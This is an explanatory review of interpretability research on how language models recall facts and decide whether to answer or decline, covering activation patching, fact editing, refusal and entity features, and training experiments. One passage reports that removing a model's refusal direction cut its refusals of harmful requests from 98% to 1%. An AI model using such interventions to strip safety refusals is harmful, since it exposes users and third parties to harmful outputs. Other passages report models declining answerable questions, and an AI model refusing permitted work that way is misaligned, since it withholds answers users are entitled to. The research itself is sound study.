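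The method is a form of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another layer or run. The first operation, called lock, takes the hidden state at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies it into all higher layers at the same position. If the model still answers "German", the subject needs no further processing after that layer. On average, this was true from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, though some facts needed 15 or 20 layers.

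The second operation, isolate, sends the subject's hidden state through only a few chosen layers and passes the output of each directly to the next. At the skipped layers, the researchers insert hidden states from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". Later positions then receive information about Gates from those layers, so if the model still answers "German", it did not need them. The search starts from the original token vector and at each step skips as many layers as it can while keeping the answer "German". For Merkel, a jump to layer 4 preserved "German" but a jump to layer 5 gave "English", and from layer 4 the next jump could go as far as layer 8. The search produces a minimal path in which each remaining layer is meant to be essential.

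These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the token vector as a step, so recalling a single fact normally takes several layers. About 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer before the answer became available, compared with 33% of Llama's. The word "non-contiguous" in the title therefore describes Qwen much better than Llama.

The experiments also make the boundary between enrichment and extraction less clear. Hochman and colleagues inserted the subject's finished hidden state into all the higher layers and filled the lower layers with states for the wrong person. Llama then lost the right answer on 45% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%, though both should have kept it if the last position read only the finished state. In those cases, later positions must also have drawn on the subject's hidden state before it was finished. About 15% of the paths needed correct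 information to leave the subject at the first layer, which the researchers had not expected.

Most facts also had a backup path. When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into deeper layers, they found a different sufficient path for 80% of the prompts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. In roughly a third of the prompts, they could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They searched only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be more paths.

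It is less clear what the backup paths do in ordinary use. The intervention forces the computation to take them, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these paths may be useless remnants of training. Their depth also depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the correct person's state instead of the wrong person's, the backup paths ended three or four layers deeper, while the main paths hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether a model switches to a backup path when further training damages the main one. If it does, the model could still recall a fact after a good deal of damage to the weights that normally produce it.

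### Why editing a fact does not reveal its location

The idea that a fact has one location owes much to Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They corrupted the subject's tokens, then restored individual hidden states to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive computations were in middle feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens. Altering the weights of one such layer changed the fact that the model stated, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

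Hase and colleagues undermined this inference in 2023 by showing that editing can succeed in layers other than those the locating method identifies, and often works best there. Hochman and colleagues suggest an explanation. If recall needs several transformations in a row, editing any one of them can change the answer, wherever the information originally came from. This is plausible, but they did not test it by editing facts. Bau Lab's course notes, *Factual Association*, raise the related objection that many parameters and layers take part in recall, which complicates editing a fact with one simple change to one weight matrix.

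A successful edit may also leave the old fact in place. Chughtai and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Thibodeau suggesting that Meng and colleagues' edits may merely introduce a "loud" fact. Such an edit would add enough votes for the new answer to outweigh the old one, while the weights that support the old answer remain. Fine-tuning could also override an old fact without removing it.

### Separating the request from the fact

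A hidden state can affect an answer by specifying which fact the model should retrieve or by carrying the fact itself. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, call the first routing and the second content. They measured both at the last position of the prompt, where some researchers also look for learned facts in fine-tuned models. They used questions about which continent a country, such as Kenya or China, is in.

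The most detailed tests used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. To measure content, Wei and colleagues recorded hidden states for six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe. The averages for the three continents define a plane, and a state counts as containing "Africa" if it lies near the African average in this plane. To measure routing, they took the difference between the state for a question about Kenya and the state for one about China. They then removed the part of this difference that lies in the content plane, along with a direction linked to choosing between items listed in a prompt. The remaining direction, r, should indicate which country the question is about but not which continent.

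They then edited the hidden state h along r. If α is the position of h along r, measured from the midpoint between the two questions, the edits are

deletion: h − αr

reversal: h − 2αr.

Deletion moves the state to the midpoint, and reversal moves it the same distance past the midpoint, onto the other country's side. Any change to a hidden state might disrupt an answer, so the researchers also made eight random changes of equal length. They report the average loss of margin from an edit minus the average loss from the most damaging random change.

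On 24 new pairs of countries, r distinguished the two requests at every layer, even in wordings not used to construct it. But layers 28 to 36 were the only ones where deleting or reversing r reduced the margin more than the random changes did. At layer 32, the corrected loss was 2.4 for deletion and 7.2 for reversal. A probe can therefore read the request from the hidden state many layers before editing it there affects the answer, so finding information with a probe does not show that the model is using it at that layer.

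Deletion and reversal mostly changed the margin without changing the answer. After deletion, all 96 test questions kept the right answer, and after reversal, 15 of them switched to the other country's continent. Replacing the entire hidden state with the one from the other question switched all 96, but this also transfers the content. Reversal at layer 32 also moved the content at layer 36 towards the wrong continent, while deletion had no clear effect on that content. The experiment thus shows that r can steer which fact the model forms, but not that the model needs r at that layer to form the right one.

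The timing in Qwen suggests that routing and content overlap. The routing component begins a sustained rise, relative to the size of the whole hidden state, at layer 21. By then the content plane already favours the right continent for 70% of the questions, and this share reaches 97% at layer 28. Removing the content starts to damage the answer at layer 27. In a reanalysis of the same data, deleting r at layers 28 to 31 reduced the later content, so the request still seems to shape the fact while the fact is becoming important for the answer.

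### A shift from request to fact, and how models differ

Wei and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on a slightly different task. The prompt listed two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. The routing direction was the average difference between these two requests, so it was the same for every pair of countries. In the table, a layer counts as sensitive if deleting the direction there did more damage than the random changes in all three groups of test questions. The last three columns give the corrected loss of margin on 24 further pairs, averaged over a few earlier or later layers fixed in advance. The losses can be compared only within a model.

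| Model | Total layers | Sensitive to routing | Sensitive to content | Earlier routing loss | Later routing loss | Later content loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 36 | 27–29, 31 | 27–36 | 0.52 | −0.16 | 6.04 |
| Gemma | 34 | 17, 19–24 | 18–34 | 3.28 | −0.15 | 13.27 |
| Llama | 28 | 15, 21, 24 | 14–28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 8.28 |

In the later layers of all three models, the answer depends less on the routing direction but still depends strongly on content. The later hidden states still distinguish the two requests, but this information no longer affects the answer much.

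The models differ in when this happens and how clear it is. Gemma becomes sensitive to both components around its middle layers, and Qwen only near the top. In Llama, the effect of routing is small and scattered, and it was not robust to leaving out some of the countries used to define the direction. Under a stricter test requiring an effect on at least 80% of the questions, routing mattered at one layer in Gemma, at none in Qwen, and over no sustained stretch of layers in Llama. A description such as "the request first, then the fact" therefore fits some models better than others.

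The result also depends on how one defines routing. When Wei and colleagues repeated the two-country task in Qwen with a direction constructed separately for each pair, deleting it in the last five layers still caused a corrected loss of about 3.1, compared with −0.2 for the shared direction. But the pair-specific deletions were also about five times as long, and the researchers did not compare the two directions at equal length, so either the direction or the size of the change could explain the difference. Dependence on one particular measure of the request declines in later layers, but other information about the request may still influence the answer.

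The measured "content" is more general than a preference for one word, but it does not represent the fact in a way that works for every form of answer. A change that the researchers derived from questions answered with "Africa" or "Asia" also shifted answers towards "African" or "Asian" in all three models. When the prompt assigned an arbitrary code word to each continent, the same change worked for only one of the five sets of codes that Qwen could use, and for none of those that Llama or Gemma could use. The evidence also covers only one type of fact. The researchers tried to add the original languages of books and other works, but only 52% of the screening answers were correct, too few to continue the experiment.

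Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model can hold two facts ready and choose between them. They gave the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, before instruction tuning, prompts that named two countries and asked for the capital of one. They altered the part of the hidden state that indicates which country to choose, then continued the computation twice from the same altered state, setting the choice to a different country each time. In the most successful layer, both capitals came out as intended and all other checks passed for 28 of 40 questions in one group and 34 of 44 in another. For these questions, the model selected among facts it had already retrieved. None of the three instruction-tuned models met the requirements for the final stage of this test. They may still have this ability, since the researchers measured the choice differently in them and the linear measures could miss how a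 model represents it.

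## What post-training changes inside the model: the decision to answer or decline

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it usually answers a question about an obscure person with a plausible guess. Post-training (SFT and the reinforcement learning that follows it) teaches the model to admit ignorance in some cases. The model must then choose whether to answer or decline, a choice that the experiments on recall leave out. It may choose wrongly, by declining when it stores the fact or answering when it doesn't.

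### What stays in place

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their versions after SFT alone or after all of post-training, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. After four worked examples, each model labelled short statements as true or false.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the relevant facts enter this judgement. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the true run into the false one and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". This gave a map of the layers and token positions that affect the answer. The maps for base Llama and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, one of which came from the fine-tuning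 data.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training does not change where models store facts. The correlations probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes the maps match wherever patching has little effect. Each map also averages over as many as 487 pairs of statements, so a model could lose some facts without much change to its map. As the editing experiments showed, patching can work at a place other than where the weights store the fact. The safer conclusion is that post-trained models process these facts along much the same route as before.

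Hidden states copied from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations and add new ones that the base model cannot use.

Post-training also left the models' internal signal for truth largely unchanged. Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". They used this direction to classify statements as true or false, and added it to hidden states to flip the model's answers. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the post-trained Llama models' hidden states with 78 to 99% accuracy, within four percentage points of each model's own direction. It also flipped answers about as well.

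The refusal direction behaved differently, as the base model's version had little effect on Llama Instruct. The researchers computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested it on 100 of each. Llama Instruct refused 98% of the harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The contrast was weaker in the SFT version, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added. These tests concern harmful requests, and a model may decline for lack of knowledge through a different mechanism.

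### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a direction and aⱼ is its strength. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the number of strengths above zero. Only a few directions are therefore active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers call them features.

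The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. The features that best separated the two groups across all four types were in the middle layers. One was active on unknown entities such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on known ones such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

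These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues added each feature's direction to the chat model's hidden states while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100%, and could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights reduced refusals substantially. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiments show what the features can do more clearly than how much they affect answers in ordinary use.

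Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from pretraining. The base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so fine-tuning may only have to connect this distinction to the decision to answer or decline.

### From a name to an answer or an apology

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic proposed a circuit for this connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a tool related to sparse autoencoders to trace which features raise or lower which others on a single prompt. One prompt was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model's response was an apology that it could find no record of him.

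The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. When the model is asked about Batkin's sport, the name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but their effect is weaker, so the model begins an apology. Without the chat format, the same model continues a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

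When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" feature groups, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical".

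The same circuit can explain an invented answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active.

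The published analysis covers only these four questions, about Batkin, Jordan, Karpathy and Batson, and the researchers chose cases in which their method had worked. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

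### Two choices that can fail separately

Recall determines which answer scores highest, while the circuit determines whether any answer outscores an apology. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure the second choice from the scores for the first token of the response:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal.

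The model tends to answer if Δ is positive and to decline if it is negative. In ten models, the sign of Δ matched whether the full response answered or declined about 98% of the time. The table compares Δ with the recall margin, which is the margin between the possible answers, using invented scores for a question about which country Milan is in.

| Italy | Greece | Refusal | Δ | Recall margin | Response |
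|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | Correct |
| 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Declines, though the right answer leads |
| 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Declines and avoids an error |

Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model answer without supplying a fact to answer with. An intervention on Gemma made it decline a question about a famous player, although it presumably still stored facts about him. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing, and a model that declines less often does not necessarily recall more.

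The two choices still influence each other. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity. So the signal that encourages refusal can also make recall harder.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how far the choices can be separated in Qwen3-1.7B. He found a direction in the last layer that distinguishes upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and added or subtracted it just before the model wrote its first token. He did this for 30 questions the model had answered correctly, 30 it had answered wrongly and 30 it had declined.

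Pushing the model away from refusal left at least 93% of the correct answers correct. A strong push towards refusal made every response begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but 53% of the originally correct answers were still correct. Another 33% became wrong, so forcing a different opening can disturb recall. Of the questions the model had originally answered wrongly, only 30% ended in a real refusal. The other responses began like a refusal but then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words directly, without changing any hidden state, had about the same effect. In this model, the direction mainly determines the first words of the response.

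When Kazei pushed the model away from refusal on questions it had declined, 77% of the responses were wrong. He takes this as a sign that suppressing refusal does not bring out hidden knowledge. But every question the model declined was about events after its training data ended, so it probably had no stored answer to most of them. The experiment does not test whether models decline questions about facts they store.

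### Which response is the default

Kazei's results also suggest that models differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Qwen3-1.7B declined none of the obscure questions from before its cutoff date and got about two thirds of them wrong. It declined only questions about later events, nearly all of which named a year. A search through 32,768 sparse autoencoder features found one that promotes the opening of a refusal, but none that marks wrong answers in general. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and needs a special signal to decline, the reverse of the account for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

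The behavior supports this better than the feature search does. The autoencoder came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so it could have missed a relevant feature. When Llama 3.2 3B did not correctly answer a question about later events, it declined 97.5% of the time, a result Kazei considers closer to the Claude account. He suggests that post-training sets the default, but he did not compare versions of the same model with different post-training.

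Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components behind this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer or whose supporting text lacks the necessary information. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, then trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate stayed open or closed despite pressure in the other direction. A median of 5.2% of all components met this test.

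Components that promote answering tended to come before those that promote declining. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as the result of a late correction that is too weak. On average, Δ still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the later components by up to a factor of three cut wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%.

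The division into two groups is less tidy than this summary implies. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models switch from declining to answering far more often than the reverse. Those components seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing towards an answer. A small classifier that read each circuit component's contribution separately chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and reduced unnecessary refusals to 12.7%. The final sum of scores therefore loses some of the useful information that the models compute. All this evidence concerns questions that may be unanswerable, and two of the benchmarks supply text to read, so it does not explain errors about facts that a model stores.

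### Recognising an invented name without declining

The known-entity account does not always give a reliable way to control a model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, with questions such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. In a larger set of questions, the model still made up answers to about 70% of those about invented entities.

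One sparse autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. This result may differ from that of Ferrando and colleagues because they steered with features from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they found important attribute-extracting heads in layers 18 and 20, and a feature in layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads.

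Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. The two were nearly perpendicular, at about 83 degrees, and the angle was almost the same before and after instruction tuning. They conclude that pretraining creates the gap between detecting an invented entity and declining to answer. But they built both directions from the output vectors of a few hand-picked tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot". The constant angle therefore shows that fine-tuning barely changed how those output vectors relate to each other, not that the path from detection to refusal stayed the same.

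A large angle also doesn't contradict the Anthropic circuit, in which separate groups of features recognise a name and produce an apology. The layers between them connect the two groups, so they need not point the same way. Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction did help. The model then declined 73% of new questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, while wrongly declining one of 55 questions about real entities.

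Models still decline less reliably when a question involves familiar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to decline questions where familiar associations lead to wrong answers declined only 33% of new cases.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Other researchers look for individual neurons, the units of feed-forward layers, that are active when a model gives a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then used a classifier that favours few inputs to select the neurons that best predicted errors.

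Gao and colleagues' method selected at most 0.035% of the neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. These neurons predicted whether new trivia answers were wrong with 70 to 84% accuracy, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying them generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore connect these neurons with a general tendency to comply, which would make them part of the decision to answer rather than the storage of any particular fact. But the training data contrasted facts the model could recall with facts it could not, and included no refusals, so the neurons may partly detect missing knowledge.

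The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning generally changed the selected neurons less than other neurons. This suggests that the signal comes from pretraining, in line with the known-entity features. Post-training may still change how strongly the signal influences the response.

Later tests qualify the idea of a universal set of hallucination neurons. They often report AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on other subjects. Some of the tasks, such as moral judgement and finding security flaws in code, differ greatly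 from factual recall, so poor transfer between them is not very surprising.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original task and confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The choice of neurons was less stable. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, and resampling the training data changed much of the selection. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. If those neurons mainly caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged.

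## Experiments on request wording: when a learned fact can be reached

Tests of released models rarely show why a model recalls a fact under one wording and not another, because outsiders don't know how the fact was worded in the training data. Researchers get around this by inventing facts, training a model on them in chosen wordings, and then asking for them in other wordings.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

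Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models* and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. The sentences gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

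The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, correctly predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. They got a third of the birth dates right, so their accuracy on the other five attributes averaged about 5%, and some of that came from guessing common answers. Using a larger model, 1,350 passes over the biographies or a different fine-tuning method did not solve the problem.

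Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled. Rewording without shuffling gave 41%, while five shuffled versions of the same six sentences gave 70%.

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's hidden state at different points in a biography. When each person had a single biography, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. When each person had five varied and shuffled biographies, it was almost always right as soon as the model had read the name. The model trained on single biographies had therefore linked the employer to everything that came before it (this birth date, this university, this major), and a question that gives only the name leaves out most of that. Birth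 dates were the exception to this pattern because they always came directly after the name.

Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training also helped. Accuracy on the other half was then 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2026), repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, an already pretrained model. Training on biographies first and questions second gave 35.9% accuracy on held-out people, while mixed training gave 74.7%. After two-stage training, accuracy was lower for attributes farther from the name, falling from 78.9% for birth dates to 16.4% for employers. A probe that worked on questions about people's jobs also worked fairly well on a single biographical sentence, but much less well on the full biography. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the long preceding text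 more than the difference between a statement and a question.

Repetition alone does not prevent a model from recalling a fact when a question is worded in a new way. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts in a meaningless format: a subject, an arbitrary token and the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the same facts. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B saw 100 facts about authors 20 times each and was then fine-tuned on one of them in a single question wording. It correctly answered 76% of questions in new wordings. When the fine-tuning covered 50 facts, accuracy was 35% after three passes of rote learning and 98% after ten. These results are compatible with the failure on biographies, because in the rote statements the model can link the answer only to the subject and the token.

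### Learning the form of a request before the fact

When a model fails a question in these experiments, it may have learned the fact in an unhelpful way, or it may not have learned how to respond to that kind of question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two causes in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, and invented countries and capitals.

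In the first of two training stages, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and a command ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how well they recalled the new facts must therefore come from the first stage. The table gives the percentage of new facts each copy produced correctly, averaged over eight training runs.

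| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies completed the original statement almost every time, and with about the same margin. But when the request was a list entry (the last row of the table), the copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other copy did 97.7% of the time. The statement-only copy still never gave it after four times as much training on the new facts. The right capital usually failed to rank first even among the 2,000 invented capitals, so the model wasn't merely continuing the list with something other than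 a capital.

The list entry differs from the labelled entry in the first stage only by the dash at the start, so it was less new to the five-form copy than it may seem. Two of the requests, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", share no pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage form, and the five-form copy still failed on these most of the time. The first stage taught the model to give an answer after certain endings, and this carried over to new facts, but recall still depended on wording.

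The carryover from the first stage had little to do with the facts it taught. Accuracy on the list entry was 90.0% when the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, and still 63.9% when it paired every country with another country's capital. The wrong capitals may not explain the lower figure, since that version used only labelled entries and the researchers did not match the amount of text.

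In another experiment, Jang and colleagues skipped the five-form stage and wrote a small share of the new facts in the five forms. They then tested the model on facts it had seen only as statements. Writing just 1% of the facts in the five forms raised accuracy on the list entry from 0 to 12.2%, and writing 20% that way raised it to 74.4%. With 5% of the facts in the five forms, accuracy was 38.1%, compared with only 0.3% when the same share was reworded as other statements.

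The words just before the answer mattered most. For the copy trained only on statements, changing the end of the list entry from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from 0 to 94.8%. The researchers also tried 15 requests ending in "is" and counted how many of the final tokens matched the training statement, treating the country's name as one token. Average accuracy was 2% when only "is" matched and 97% when the last four tokens did. "The capital in X is" worked 89.1% of the time, while "For X, the capital is", which contains the same key words, worked 2.2% of the time. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

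### The hidden state just before the answer

The final words of a request affect the answer through the hidden state at the last position, which Jang and colleagues call the context state. They tested its role by activation patching in the copy trained only on statements. As the model processed the list entry, they replaced its context state at layer 4 of 24 with the one from the statement about the same country. This raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3%. The reverse replacement cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random state of the same length did not help, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

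The inserted state did not need to come from the right fact. A state from a statement about another country's capital gave 95.1%, and one from a statement about a currency gave 94.6%, so the context state at this layer does not supply the answer. It seems to prepare the model to complete a statement, and later layers can then draw the capital from the position of the country's name, as in the three-step account of recall.

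A single direction reproduced most of the effect. This direction was the average state after "The value of X is" minus the average state after "The value of X:". Adding it to the context state of the list entry raised accuracy from 0 to 92.1%. A direction computed from capitals worked almost as well for birth years, and vice versa.

This direction comes from two prompts that differ only in their last token, so it mostly represents the difference between "is" and a colon and is narrower than a general switch for recall. It also matters less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already recalled 60.3% of the facts from the list entry. In that model, a full correction to the context state raised accuracy to 99.3%, and the same correction with this direction removed still gave 94.4%.

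These replacements show what the context state does after a model has learned a fact, but Jang and colleagues also changed the state during training. They trained the model on the usual statements, but just before many of the answers they shifted the context state at layer 4 towards its average for a list entry, a labelled entry or a question, using shifts calculated from other facts. They then tested the model without any shift, using "The capital of X:" or its equivalent for birth years. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

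| Model and facts | No shift in training | Random shift | Targeted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

This is the strongest evidence that the context state during learning affects later recall, because the training sentences were the same in all three conditions. A likely explanation is that training raises an answer's score mainly for hidden states similar to the one present at the time. If a model learns a fact only in the state that follows "is", it may not retrieve that fact in the state that follows a colon. The test request was new, but it ended in a colon, as did all three forms used to construct the shifts, so the experiment does not show that a shift can make a fact retrievable for every kind of request.

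### Facts that a model can state but not combine

A model may also need a learned fact as a step towards another answer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on real biomedical facts, most of them new to the models. Two of the facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Dai and colleagues call this a chaining question because the answer to the first step is the subject of the second.

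After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled nearly all of them individually but answered few chaining questions. Models trained on the facts behind one question at a time eventually answered 30 to 61% of the chaining questions, depending on the model and the method of fine-tuning. They typically needed two to six more passes over the facts after memorising them.

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues used a version of activation patching called self-patching. While the model processed a chaining question, they copied its hidden states at the first entity ("embryo") from one layer into another, then let the computation continue. They repeated this for every pair of layers. Because the states come from the same question, self-patching adds no outside information, and it works even if the model has never answered the question correctly.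 The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on 1,000 facts.

| Model | Individual facts | Chaining | Chaining with self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

Chaining accuracy was even lower, at 5 to 8%, on academic facts, such as those about papers and their authors. Self-patching raised it to between 18 and 31%. The most effective changes moved states from early or late layers into middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores new facts where it can recall them directly, but that the middle layers, which do the reasoning, do not receive them in a usable form.

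The figures for self-patching are an upper limit. A question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, which allows 784 attempts per question in a model with 28 layers. As a control, the researchers inserted the state from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy in the Qwen models to only 15 to 19%. But they inserted it only at the layer it came from, so a 28-layer model had just 28 attempts. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the gain depends on the right fact. Layer-wise self-distillation, a training method based on the same idea, provides better evidence because it improved chaining without any search for a successful pair.

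Even if the gain is real, this does not show that the facts are in the wrong layers. Moving a late state into a middle layer also gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. That second pass could help a model that identified IGFBP3 too late to look up the drug. It would not explain why early states also work, because moving them forward skips layers.

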